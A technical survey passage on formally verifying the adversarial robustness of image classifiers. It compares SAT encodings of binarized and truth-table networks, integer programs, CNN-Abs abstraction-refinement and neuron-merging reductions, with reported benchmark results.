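In a binarized network, weights and neuron outputs are either −1 or 1. The product of a weight and an input is 1 if the two agree and −1 if they don't. If k of n inputs agree with their weights, the weighted sum is k − (n − k) = 2k − n. A neuron that outputs 1 when its sum is at least C therefore outputs 1 when at least (n + C)/2 inputs agree with their weights. For example, a neuron with weights 1, −1 and 1 and C = 1 outputs 1 if at least two of the conditions x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 and x₃ = 1 hold.

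In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) encoded this test exactly as a SAT formula. Such a formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of its literals (variables or their negations) to be true. To check robustness, the formula also includes the allowed changes to the picture and the condition that a wrong label has the highest score, so any solution is an adversarial example.

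Clauses can't count directly. To require at least 8 of 16 literals without extra variables, the formula needs a clause for every group of nine literals, because any nine must include one that holds. There are 11,440 such groups. Narodytska and colleagues use a sequential counter instead. It has a variable r(i, j) that is true exactly when at least j of the first i literals hold, and one rule connects these variables:

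r(i, j) holds if and only if r(i − 1, j) holds, or literal i and r(i − 1, j − 1) both hold.

Each use of the rule takes four clauses. A counter for n literals and a threshold of D needs about nD extra variables, so its size grows with the square of the fan-in when D is half of n. The table applies this to the example network, assuming binary neurons and pixels and ignoring the edges of the image.

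| Layer | Inputs per neuron | Extra variables per neuron | Extra variables in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 16 | 128 | 0.4 million |
| Second convolution | 256 | 32,768 | 51 million |
| Second layer, if fully connected | 3,136 | 4.9 million | 7.7 billion |
| Dense layer | 1,568 | 1.2 million | 123 million |

Small windows make the equation for a second-layer neuron 12 times shorter in a MILP, but here they make its counter 150 times smaller. Because of the same quadratic growth, the dense layer needs more than twice as many variables as the whole second convolution, even though it has only 100 neurons.

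Narodytska and colleagues tested only fully connected networks, with hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons. Their formulas had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average. They chose 200 MNIST digits and let each pixel change by one brightness step. The SAT solver settled 180 of them within 300 seconds each, while an integer program for the same network settled 130. On digits with photographs as backgrounds and changes of up to five steps, the SAT solver settled 104 and the integer program 70.

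### Sparse filters and a solver that counts

In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) made convolutional binarized networks practical to verify. One of their two convolutional architectures has the same layers as the example network. The other has four convolutions and two dense layers of 512 neurons, and Tjeng and colleagues had already verified a real-valued version of it.

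Their solver, MiniSatCS, handles counting tests without translating them into clauses. For each test, it keeps a running count of the literals assigned true and those assigned false. Suppose an output y is true exactly when at most b of n literals are true. Once more than b literals are true, the solver sets y to false, and once n − b are false, it sets y to true. If y is already true and b literals are true, it sets all the others to false. MiniSatCS was faster on average than every other solver in their tests, by factors from 1.35 to about 5,100.

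Jia and Rinard also changed the training so that each neuron has fewer inputs. They allow weights of zero as well as −1 and 1, and a zero weight removes an input. The usual method sets every weight below some threshold to zero. Their method, BinMask, trains a separate number for each weight, and this number determines whether the weight is kept. The table compares the two methods on the example architecture, trained on MNIST without defence against adversarial examples. The solving times are for 40 images with a pixel limit of 0.1 and a time limit of one hour.

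| | Threshold | BinMask |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weights, first convolution | 16% | 91% |
| Zero weights, second convolution | 40% | 90% |
| Zero weights, dense layer | 84% | 83% |
| Zero weights, scores | 36% | 92% |
| Zero weights, whole network | 81% | 84% |
| Mean solving time | 756 s | 0.002 s |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 97.59% | 97.35% |

The two networks have almost the same total share of zeros because the dense layer holds 94% of the weights, but their convolutions differ greatly. On average, a second-layer neuron keeps about 154 of its 256 inputs with the threshold and 26 with BinMask. Each filter weight appears at every position on the grid, so one more zero in a second-layer filter shortens 49 counts. These results are the best evidence in this literature that the fan-in of convolutional neurons can determine solving time. However, the two networks were trained separately,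 so their weights also differ in other ways.

When the larger architecture was trained with sparse filters for a pixel limit of 0.3, the average threshold in its counting tests was still 148, and the solver timed out on 65% of the images. Jia and Rinard then added a training penalty for thresholds above five. A low threshold makes a counter smaller and lets the solver determine a neuron's output sooner. The average threshold fell to 2.7 and the mean solving time fell from 2,443 seconds to 0.005, but accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 98.88% to 96.26%.

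Training contributed more to this result than the new solver. An ordinary SAT solver with sequential counters took 0.24 seconds on the network with low thresholds, whereas MiniSatCS took 2,443 seconds on the network without them.

### Binarized and real-valued networks compared

Jia and Rinard compared their binarized networks with real-valued networks of the same architectures, which Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues had trained to have stable ReLUs and verified as MILPs. On MNIST with a pixel limit of 0.3, verifying the small binarized network took 0.015 seconds per image, including the time to build the formula, compared with 7.1 seconds for the real-valued network. Verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classified correctly and the verifier proved robust, was 66.4% for the binarized network and 80.7% for the real-valued one.

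The large binarized network did better than its real-valued counterpart at this limit (77.6% against 59.6%), but 24% of the real-valued cases timed out. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2/255, the small binarized network reached 26.1% and the small real-valued network reached 45.9%.

Part of the binarized networks' robustness comes from rounding the input. On MNIST, Jia and Rinard round each pixel to a multiple of 0.61 before the first layer. A change of up to 0.3 then leaves each pixel with at most two possible levels, so one true/false variable is enough to describe it. A black pixel can't change level, because 0.3 still rounds to zero. Most of an MNIST picture is black background, so rounding alone prevents an attacker from changing most of the rounded input. A real-valued network could use the same rounding.

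Binarized networks also avoid the rounding errors that can undermine proofs about real-valued networks. Most exact verifiers ignore these errors, and Jia and Rinard had shown in separate work that an attacker can exploit them to fool a network that exact verification had found robust. Verifying a binarized network involves only true/false values and whole numbers, so the formula matches what the network computes.

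### Listing every case

If a neuron has few binary inputs, the verifier can try every combination of inputs, record the outputs and turn the resulting truth table into clauses, without needing a counter. *Truth-Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and Hooi, 2022) builds convolutional networks around this idea. Their filters have binary inputs and outputs, but the weights inside can be any real numbers.

They illustrate it with a 2×2 filter that has weights 10, −1, 3 and −5 for the bits x₀, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The filter outputs 1 if the weighted sum is positive. The table lists the eight cases with x₀ = 0. (Three of the sums printed in the paper are off by one, but the outputs are right.)

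| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

When x₀ = 1, every sum is 10 larger. The smallest is then 4, so the output is always 1. The filter therefore outputs 1 if x₀ holds, or if x₂ holds and x₃ doesn't. The weight of −1 on x₁ is too small to change any output, so x₁ drops out of the formula. Written as clauses, an output of 1 requires both of these:

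- x₀ or x₂
- x₀ or not x₃

Two more clauses make the output 1 whenever the condition holds, for a total of four. Giving each row of the table its own clause would take 16. Benamira and colleagues find the shortest form with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying truth tables. A single binarized neuron can't compute this function because it only counts how many literals hold, so x₀ can't be enough on its own while x₂ and the negation of x₃ are needed together.

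A filter's calculation can be more complicated than a weighted sum because its table records only inputs and outputs. Benamira and colleagues put a small hidden layer inside each filter, usually with eight real-valued neurons. The filter still has the same number of input bits, so its table stays the same size. In training for large changes, the hidden layer raised one model's accuracy on unaltered images from 92.4% to 95.8% on MNIST and from 28.1% to 47.1% on CIFAR-10.

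Weight sharing helps more here than in the earlier methods. In a MILP, a neuron's bounds depend on the pixels in its window, so each neuron of a filter needs its own calculation. A truth table is the same for every image, so the verifier computes one per filter in advance and uses it at every position.

### Keeping the number of inputs small

A filter with n input bits has 2^n cases, the same growth that makes the complete list of inequalities for a real-valued ReLU too long to write down. Benamira and colleagues normally limit n to 9, which gives 512 cases. *Truth Table Net*, a 2024 follow-up by Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, allows up to 16 bits, or 65,536 cases. Finding the shortest formula is practical only up to 12 bits, so beyond that they use a method that gives a compact formula but not necessarily the shortest.

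A filter normally covers all channels of the previous layer, so a small window alone doesn't keep n this low. A 2×2 filter over 32 channels has 128 inputs. Benamira and colleagues therefore divide the channels into g groups and let each filter cover only one group, which gives n = k²C/g. With 16 groups, each filter in this example covers two channels and has 8 inputs.

In the example network, a first-layer filter has 16 inputs and would just fit the larger limit. A second-layer filter has 256, so it would need 16 groups, with one channel in each. The MNIST networks with the highest verified accuracy also have one channel per group. Each second-layer filter covers a 3×3 window in one of 48 channels, so the network doesn't combine information from different channels until the final layer.

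The final layer is too wide for a truth table because it computes each label's score from all the bits that the last filters produce, up to 8,112 in the MNIST networks. When the final weights are limited to a few values, comparing two scores becomes a counting test like that of a binarized neuron. Benamira and colleagues give these tests to MiniCard, an existing solver that handles counting directly.

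### Which bits can change

For a given image, the verifier works out which binary pixels can change within the limit, marks them as unknown, and treats the rest as constants. Each input of a filter is then 0, 1 or unknown, so a filter with nine inputs has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible input patterns. Benamira and colleagues compute a reduced formula for every pattern in advance and look up the right one at each position.

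In the 2×2 example, if x₀ is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the unknown bits, so the next layer receives a constant. If x₀ is 0, x₂ is 1 and x₃ is unknown, the output is the negation of x₃. The previous section's patch method treats a neuron as constant only if no changed pixel can reach it. A truth table also identifies neurons that a change can reach but not affect. As long as the unknown bits vary independently, it identifies every such neuron, even for filters with a hidden layer, where interval arithmetic could miss some.

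On MNIST with a pixel limit of 0.3, the formulas for a network called Model B averaged about 4,000 clauses and 1,000 variables. Those for Jia and Rinard's binarized network had 21,000 clauses and 48,000 variables. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the figures were 1,000 clauses and 400 variables for Model B, and 9,000 clauses and 13,000 variables for the binarized network.

The architectures also differ, so the reduction can't be attributed entirely to truth tables. Model B has only two layers of filters before the final layer, and each bit they produce depends on a 7×7-pixel patch. The binarized network on MNIST has four convolutions and two hidden dense layers.

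Benamira and colleagues also trained a binarized network with Model B's architecture. Verifying it took 0.01 seconds per image, compared with 0.57 seconds for Model B, but its verified accuracy was only 49.5%, compared with 80.4%. The advantage of truth tables in this comparison was therefore accuracy, probably because of the real-valued weights and hidden layers.

### Two results for the same setting

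The two papers on Truth Table nets report conflicting results on how robust the networks are. The table shows their results next to those of Jia and Rinard's larger architecture. "Natural" means accuracy on unaltered images.

| Images and pixel limit | Truth tables: natural | Verified, 2022 | Verified, 2024 | Binarized: natural | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.33% | 97.12% | 95.12% | 97.46% | 91.68% |
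| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.43% | 86.24% | 66.24% | 96.36% | 77.59% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.23% | 34.32% | 32.32% | 47.35% | 30.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.13% | 23.08% | 21.08% | 35.00% | 22.55% |

The 86.24% figure is for Model C, the largest of three MNIST networks in the 2022 paper. The smallest, Model A, had a verified accuracy of 66.5%, close to the 2024 figure, but a natural accuracy of only 91.2%. The 2024 result has the same natural accuracy as Model C, 97.43%, and its description, with nine-bit tables and one-bit weights in the final layer, also fits Model C.

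The two papers report identical natural accuracies in all four rows, but their verified accuracies differ by exactly 2, 20, 2 and 2 percentage points. Newly trained networks would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, which looks more like a correction or a copying error in one of the tables. The main text of the later paper doesn't explain the difference, but the paper does describe weaker results under large changes as a limitation, which fits the lower figure. It seems safer to rely on 66%, in which case the binarized network is clearly better at this limit.

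The formula with 4,000 clauses belongs to Model B, not to the model with the disputed 86%.

### How fast verification is

In the 2022 tests on MNIST with a limit of 0.3, verification took 0.56 seconds per image on average, nearly five times as long as for Jia and Rinard's network. The solver took only about 0.0008 seconds of this, and building the formula took almost all the rest. The 2024 paper reports a total of 0.065 seconds. No verification in either paper timed out.

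Benamira and colleagues also compared their method with α,β-CROWN on seven sets of problems from the VNN-COMP competition. Verifying their own networks took an average of 0.06 seconds per image on MNIST and 0.14 on CIFAR-10, whereas α,β-CROWN took 96 and 175 seconds on the competition's networks. They report speed-ups of 1,600 and 1,250 times.

These ratios reflect differences between the networks as well as between the verifiers, and Benamira and colleagues say that the results are not directly comparable with the competition. α,β-CROWN also timed out on 13% of the MNIST problems and 27% of the CIFAR-10 ones, so its averages depend partly on the time limit. It needed only about two seconds per image on the ResNet in Liao and colleagues' tests, which its designers had trained for easy verification. The speed-up mainly shows how much time a designer can save by choosing a network that is easy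 to verify, and it doesn't help someone who already has an ordinary network.

### The loss of accuracy

The CIFAR-10 network for a limit of 8/255 classifies only 31% of unaltered images correctly. Real-valued networks also lose accuracy at this limit, but less. Benamira and colleagues cite one by De Palma and colleagues with 51.4% natural and 27.9% verified accuracy. Verifying it took 237 seconds per image and left 12.6% of cases undecided. At 2/255 the difference is larger. De Palma and colleagues reached 78.2% natural and 62.0% verified accuracy, while truth-table networks reached 49.2% and at most 34.3%.

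Small tables explain only part of the lost accuracy. In a test of natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, a network with nine-bit tables reached 54.1%, an ordinary real-valued network with the same 7×7 patches reached 66.2%, and a binarized one reached 53.5%. Increasing n to 27 raised the truth-table network's accuracy to 58.1%. The drop from 54% to 31% probably comes mostly from training the network to resist large changes.

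The 2024 paper measures the effect of n over a wider range on CIFAR-10:

| Input bits per filter | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy | 77.5% | 81.2% | 84.3% | 86.0% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

Unlike the networks in the verification tests, these networks begin with an ordinary real-valued convolution, so the table doesn't show what a verified network could achieve. Without that layer, a network with six-bit truth tables reached 50.1% and needed 565,000 gates as a logic circuit, while one with 12-bit truth tables reached 70.8% and needed 189 million.

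The limit on n matters most for large images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Benamira and colleagues reached 45.9% accuracy in 2022 with 48 input bits per filter. A complete table for such a filter would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ rows, and they could not convert the network into a SAT formula. The 2024 version reached 41.6% with 16 bits per filter. Its tables are small enough to compute, but the paper reports verification only for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

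### Integer programs for binarized networks

In Narodytska and colleagues' tests, the SAT solver settled more problems than the integer program, but integer programs are easy to adapt to different limits on the change to the input, such as a limit on the total change over all pixels. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) improved the integer programs by combining all the wrong labels in one program, instead of solving a separate program for each, and by searching the network layer by layer for constraints that tighten the relaxation.

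The simplest such fact is that a neuron always gives the same output. The test for this maximises and minimises the neuron's sum over all values of the previous layer that the known facts allow. A second kind of fact concerns pairs of neurons. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 if at least two of the bits a, b and c are 1, and another outputs 1 if at least two of them are 0. Either neuron can output 1, but not both at once, so their outputs satisfy y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1. Each test needs only a small integer program that covers one layer.

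Kim and Luedtke used fully connected MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons and mostly limited the total change. The table gives the results on 445 problems with a one-hour time limit. The times and case counts are geometric means.

| Method | Solved | Mean time | Cases in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program for all labels | 376 | 212 s | 9,228 |
| With inequalities for single neurons | 370 | 259 s | 9,501 |
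| With fixed outputs | 388 | 41 s | 78 |
| With fixed outputs and pairs | 431 | 26 s | 7.3 |

The inequalities in the second row come from a family that describes one binarized neuron as tightly as possible. As with real-valued neurons, the size of the family grows exponentially with the fan-in. Anderson and colleagues' cuts made a large difference on real-valued networks, but these inequalities slowed the solver down. Here, facts that link several neurons helped much more than a perfect description of each neuron on its own. Kim and Luedtke did not run a SAT solver on the same problems, so it is unclear whether integer programs have caught up with SAT solvers.

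They tested no convolutional networks, but small windows should shorten the search for pairs. If the only known facts about the previous layer are fixed outputs, nothing links two neurons whose windows don't overlap, so testing them as a pair can't reveal anything new. In the second layer of the example network, about 184,000 of the 1.2 million pairs have overlapping windows.

### Gates with two inputs

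In a logic-gate network, every neuron is a gate with two input bits, so its truth table has four rows and there are only 16 possible gates. The connections are random and stay fixed during training, which only selects the type of each gate. Each label has its own block of output bits, and the network predicts the label whose block contains the most ones.

These networks can be accurate for their size. In the 2024 comparison by Benamira and colleagues, a logic-gate network with 512,000 gates reached 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a Truth Table net of about the same size reached 50.1%. The largest logic-gate network, with 5.1 million gates, reached 62.1%.

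Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) encoded such networks exactly as SAT formulas in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*. They checked fairness and robustness over all possible inputs, using two copies of the network as VHAGaR does. For fairness, they looked for two people who differ only in an attribute such as gender or ethnicity but receive different labels, at least one with high confidence. Their networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and classified personal data from tables, such as credit applications and census records, instead of images.

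For almost every model, the verifier found the lowest confidence above which the network is fair. The exceptions were some of the German credit data models with more than 100 gates per layer, for which verification did not finish within eight hours.

The gates are unlikely to be the cause, because after three layers of two-input gates each output bit depends on at most 2³ = 8 input bits, so a table with 256 rows would describe it completely. The formula also has to count the output bits for each label, compare the counts and calculate the confidence, which involves every output at once. Kresse and colleagues found that verification was generally faster with more labels, probably because each label then has fewer output bits and the confidence can take fewer different values.

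## Rewriting the network as a smaller fully connected one

Truth tables and binarized neurons help only if the designer builds the network around them. For an existing ordinary convolutional network, a verifier can instead construct a smaller network and search it. A proof about the smaller network also holds for the original, provided the smaller network can produce every output the original can. Many verifiers accept only fully connected layers, so they first rewrite each convolution as an ordinary weight matrix.

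### Unrolling a small convolution

Take a one-dimensional convolution with five inputs u₁ to u₅, a kernel of three weights (2, −1, 3) and a bias of 1. The kernel fits at three positions, so the layer has three outputs. As a fully connected layer, it has these weights:

| | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | u₄ | u₅ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| v₂ | 0 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
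| v₃ | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |

Each row contains the same three weights, shifted one column to the right of the row above, with zeros everywhere else. A stride of 2 would keep only the first and third rows. Padding the input with one zero at each end would add two rows in which part of the kernel lies outside the input: −1, 3, 0, 0, 0 at the top and 0, 0, 0, 2, −1 at the bottom.

Unrolling an image places its rows of pixels one after another, so zeros separate the rows of the kernel. For a 4×4 kernel on a 28×28 image, each row of the matrix has four runs of four weights, with 24 zeros between consecutive runs. With several input channels, each row of the matrix has one such block per channel.

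Zhang and Xu convert pooling layers in the same way. Average pooling over a 2×2 block becomes a matrix row with four entries of 1/4. No matrix can compute a maximum, so for max-pooling they use a matrix of zeros and ones to pick out the inputs of each block, then apply the maximum as the layer's activation function. A verifier that supports only ReLUs can encode max(a, b) as a + max(b − a, 0).

Unrolling doesn't change the network's outputs, but it can take a lot of memory if the software doesn't skip the zeros. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) describes an incomplete verifier for when one party keeps the network secret and another keeps the picture secret. Its protocol for multiplying secret matrices treats them as dense. A convolution with 64 channels on a 32×32 grid then becomes a 65,536 × 65,536 matrix with 4.3 billion entries. With 3×3 kernels,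 only about 36 million entries are nonzero, and they repeat 36,864 different weights. The paper projects terabytes of communication to verify one network of this kind, and its experiments cover only fully connected networks.

### Cutting the network at one layer

Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, shrink the network by cutting it at a single layer. Their verifier, CNN-Abs, works as follows:

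1. Find the deepest convolution or max-pooling layer with no fully connected layer before it.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound for every neuron in that layer.
3. Delete the connections into these neurons and let each one take any value within its bounds, as if it were an input.
4. Remove all earlier neurons that no longer have a path to the output.
5. Search the smaller network with an exact verifier. If there is no counterexample, the property holds for the original network.
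6. If there is one, run the original network on the picture it contains. If that picture also violates the property there, the counterexample is genuine.
7. Otherwise, restore the connections into some of the cut neurons, together with the earlier neurons they depend on, and go back to step 5.

For any allowed picture, the cut neurons' values in the original network lie within the bounds. If the smaller network receives those values as inputs, it computes the same scores as the original. So the proof in step 5 that no output of the smaller network violates the property also holds for the original.

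The converse fails because the cut neurons can now vary independently. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons p and q both equal x, and the output is y = p − q, which is always 0. If the verifier cuts q and lets it take any value from −1 to 1, y can be anything from −2 to 2. The smaller network still suffices to prove that y never reaches 5. But if the verifier checks whether y can reach 1, the search returns x = 1 and q = −1, which gives y = 2 in the smaller network but y = 0 in the original, so the verifier has to restore q.

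Enough refinement restores the whole network, so CNN-Abs is exact as long as the verifier in step 5 is exact. In the worst case, though, it solves the full problem after wasting time on smaller ones.

Small windows limit how much of the network step 7 restores. The smallest network in the experiments has 36 neurons in its last pooling layer and 1,809 hidden neurons before it. One pooling neuron depends on only 89 of those hidden neurons and on 8×8 pixels, so restoring it brings back about 5% of what the cut removed. If the earlier layers were fully connected, restoring one pooling neuron would bring back all 1,809 hidden neurons. Ostrovsky and colleagues therefore expect the method to remove very few neurons from fully connected networks.

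### CNN-Abs compared with plain Marabou

Ostrovsky and colleagues ran the search with Marabou, an exact verifier that splits ReLUs into cases and computes bounds with linear programs. They trained three MNIST networks. Network A has two blocks, each with a convolution, ReLUs and 2×2 max-pooling, followed by a dense layer of 40 ReLUs and ten output scores. Network B has two channels per convolution instead of one, and Network C adds a third block to B. The networks have 2,719, 4,564 and 4,636 neurons respectively, counting pixels and treating the input and output of each ReLU as separate neurons.

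Network A has 860 ReLUs and 205 pooling neurons, but after the first cut its output depends only on 36 free values and the 40 ReLUs of the dense layer.

For each network and pixel limit, the researchers used 100 images and tested whether the label with the second-highest score could overtake the highest-scoring one. Each run was limited to one hour, and each search of a smaller network to 800 seconds. The table shows how many problems each method solved and, in brackets, its mean time on those problems.

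| Network | Pixel limit | Plain Marabou | CNN-Abs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 100 (12 s) | 100 (14 s) |
| A | 0.02 | 87 (82 s) | 94 (69 s) |
| A | 0.03 | 71 (149 s) | 87 (104 s) |
| B | 0.01 | 96 (159 s) | 97 (120 s) |
| B | 0.02 | 51 (343 s) | 67 (220 s) |
| B | 0.03 | 9 (749 s) | 22 (619 s) |
| C | 0.01 | 76 (243 s) | 79 (161 s) |
| C | 0.02 | 15 (696 s) | 22 (357 s) |
| C | 0.03 | 1 (893 s) | 5 (465 s) |

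CNN-Abs solved 573 of the 900 problems, and plain Marabou solved 506. On the problems that both solved, CNN-Abs was 15.7% faster on average. That is a modest gain for a method that removes most of the network, and these networks are small. Tjeng and colleagues had verified a network with 48,064 ReLUs five years earlier, although it was trained for robustness, which made it easier to verify.

The stage at which CNN-Abs reached its answers helps to explain the result:

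| Stage | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| While computing bounds | 147 | 0 |
| With the whole layer cut | 349 | 9 |
| After restoring some neurons | 17 | 5 |
| On the full original network | 13 | 33 |

Most proofs needed no refinement, but most counterexamples needed the full network. While the whole layer is cut, the pixels are not connected to the output, so the image in a counterexample is arbitrary and shows a real error only by chance. CNN-Abs therefore had no advantage over plain Marabou on problems with a counterexample, but it proved 61 properties on which Marabou timed out.

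Small windows had little direct effect on these results. Cutting an entire layer removes everything before it, whether the earlier layers are convolutional or fully connected. Only partial refinement benefits from small dependence sets, and it settled just 22 of the 573 problems.

The order in which neurons were restored also mattered little. In a separate test on Network A, Ostrovsky and colleagues cut the first ReLU layer and compared five ways of ranking its neurons, such as by distance from the image centre or by average value on images with the same label. They solved 75 to 77 of 100 problems with each of the five rankings and 73 with a random order.

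### Tighter limits on a maximum

Better bounds in step 2 make false counterexamples less likely. The linear programs that compute these bounds need linear limits on each max-pooling neuron, and Ostrovsky and colleagues found tighter limits than earlier verifiers used.

Suppose a pooling neuron computes m = max(c₀, c₁), where c₀ lies between −2 and 2 and c₁ between −3 and 3. For a given c₁, the largest possible m is max(2, c₁). The new limit m ≤ 2.5 + c₁/6 is a straight line that rises from 2 at c₁ = −3 to 3 at c₁ = 3 and never falls below max(2, c₁) in between. When c₀ = 2 and c₁ = 0, the true maximum is 2. The new limits allow m to be at most 2.5, whereas the best earlier ones allowed 3.

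Ostrovsky and colleagues prove that for blocks of any size, their limits are at least as tight as those from three earlier relaxations combined. In a small network with two pooling neurons, the new limits lower the upper bound on the output from 7 to 6.5. The experiments don't separate the effect of the tighter limits from that of cutting the network, so how much the limits contribute to the speed-up is unknown.

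### Merging neurons with similar values

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, remove neurons whose outputs barely change over the allowed images, and they do this in every hidden layer instead of cutting the network at one. For a value y and a tolerance δ, they group all neurons whose output always lies between y − δ and y + δ. They then delete the group and widen the next layer's biases to cover everything the deleted neurons could have contributed.

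*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which two neurons always output 0 and a third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11. Their weights into the output neuron are 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. Merging removes all three neurons, and the output neuron's bias may then be any number in that interval. An exact verifier can represent such a bias as an extra input with its own range, or replace the output neuron's equation with two inequalities.

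Convolutional networks often have many neurons with similar values, because neighbouring neurons of a filter apply the same weights to neighbouring windows. Their outputs are similar where the picture barely changes, as in a stretch of sky. With a pixel limit of 0.01, Ladner and Althoff could sort all 3,072 pixel values of one CIFAR-10 picture into 21 groups. The values of y have to come from the picture, because Ladner and Althoff could merge hardly any neurons of a convolutional sigmoid network when they used only the fixed values 0 and 1, towards which sigmoid neurons tend.

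The method starts with a very small share of the neurons and chooses δ to match. If verification fails, it keeps more neurons and tries again, returning to the original network if necessary. On three CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutions and three dense layers, with a pixel limit of 0.01, about 10% of the neurons remained on average.

Ladner and Althoff also merge pixels. They put extra layers in front of the network that only copy the image, then merge neurons in those layers. On a convolutional MNIST network, this left 28 inputs on average instead of 784, and mean verification time fell from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

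Merging relies on neurons having similar values rather than small fan-in, so it can also work on fully connected networks. On three fully connected MNIST networks with two to six layers of 256 neurons, Ladner and Althoff kept only 5% to 15% of the neurons and still verified every image they tried. A convolutional network may have few neurons that can be merged if the image contains a lot of fine texture. Small windows help only indirectly, by making neighbouring neurons more likely to receive almost the same input.

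### What merging costs, and what it saves

The interval added to a bias comes from each deleted neuron's own range, so the loss of precision depends on the widths of these ranges and the sizes of the outgoing weights, not on how similar the merged neurons are. The merged network also no longer captures that the deleted neurons varied together with the remaining ones.

Ladner and Althoff measured this loss on fully connected networks with six layers of 200 neurons and a pixel limit of 0.005. With δ = 0.1, only 76% of the images that could be verified on the original ReLU network could also be verified on the reduced one. With δ = 0.01, all of them could be verified, and the reduced network kept almost the same share of neurons, 55%. For the convolutional networks, they report that the images could still be verified after the reduction, but they don't report how much wider the output ranges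 became.

The share of neurons kept in the ReLU network hardly depended on δ because most of the deleted neurons always output zero. Deleting them loses no precision but helps an exact verifier little, because they are stable and need no binary variables in a MILP. The same is true of neurons with a narrow range around some positive value. Merging therefore removes many real variables and coefficients, but far fewer of the unstable ReLUs that make the search long. The time savings that Ladner and Althoff report come from a verifier that does no such search and instead passes zonotopes through the network. A zonotope is a set made of a centre point plus a number of fixed directions, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1.

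Zonotopes only approximate what a ReLU does to a set, so the method remains incomplete even when it returns to the original network. Any property it proves does hold, but failing to prove a property doesn't show that the property is false. Ladner and Althoff point out that the reduced network can also be exported to another verifier, and that it stays valid for any subset of the original set of pictures. A branch-and-bound verifier that splits this set could therefore build the reduced network once and reuse it for every part.

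*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) searches for a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the network's label, using merging and the kind of refinement found in CNN-Abs. If those pixels keep their values, no allowed change to the others can alter the label, and the guarantee fails if any one of them is released. The search releases one pixel after another and runs a verifier each time to check whether the label is still guaranteed, which takes one verifier call per pixel.

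Bassan and colleagues check each query on a merged network first. If the merged network is safe, the pixel can stay free. If not, they run the original network on the counterexample. They keep the pixel fixed if the counterexample is genuine and enlarge the merged network if it isn't. The table compares this method's mean time per image with that of the same search on the full network. GTSRB is a collection of traffic sign photographs.

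| Images | Full network | Merged networks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 36% |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 56% |

Both searches end with the same set of pixels, and most of the questions were answered on heavily reduced networks. Merging seems well suited to this task because the early questions are easy. They allow only a few pixels to change, so most neurons have narrow ranges and the merged network loses little precision.

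Merging also adds a step in which a software error could invalidate a proof. Elboher and colleagues propose that the verifier output two certificates for a separate program to check. The first would prove that the property holds for the merged network, and the second that the merged network covers everything the original can do. The program would check the second by confirming, layer by layer, that each widened bias follows from the deleted weights and ranges. They describe the rules for such a certificate but have not yet implemented them.

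### Exact sets with binary variables

Zhang and Xu start from the same reduction but can keep the final result exact. They compute the reachable set, which contains every output the network can produce from the allowed pictures, and represent it as a hybrid zonotope. Like an ordinary zonotope, a hybrid zonotope has a centre and directions with factors between −1 and 1. It also has directions whose factors must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations that link the factors.

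A hybrid zonotope can represent an unstable ReLU exactly by using a binary factor to select one of its two branches, whereas an ordinary zonotope has to enclose both branches in one convex shape. This factor plays the same role as the binary variable in MIPVerify's encoding, and finding the exact range of a score in the final set also requires solving MILPs. The maximum in a pooling layer can be represented exactly with binary factors too.

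Two settings trade precision for a smaller network. The first, ρ, controls which neurons the method deletes. For each neuron, Zhang and Xu multiply the width of its range by the sum of its absolute outgoing weights. If the result is at most ρ, they delete the neuron and widen the next layer's biases, as Ladner and Althoff do. For example, a neuron that ranges from 0.30 to 0.32 and whose absolute outgoing weights sum to 5 scores 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. The deleted neurons don't need to resemble each other, and the total width added to the next layer is at most ρ times the number of deleted neurons.

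Small windows can directly lower this score, because a convolutional neuron feeds fewer neurons in the next layer. In the example network with two convolutions, a first-layer neuron away from the edges has 128 outgoing weights, compared with 1,568 if the second layer were fully connected. With weights of similar size, its score would be about one-twelfth of the score in the fully connected case.

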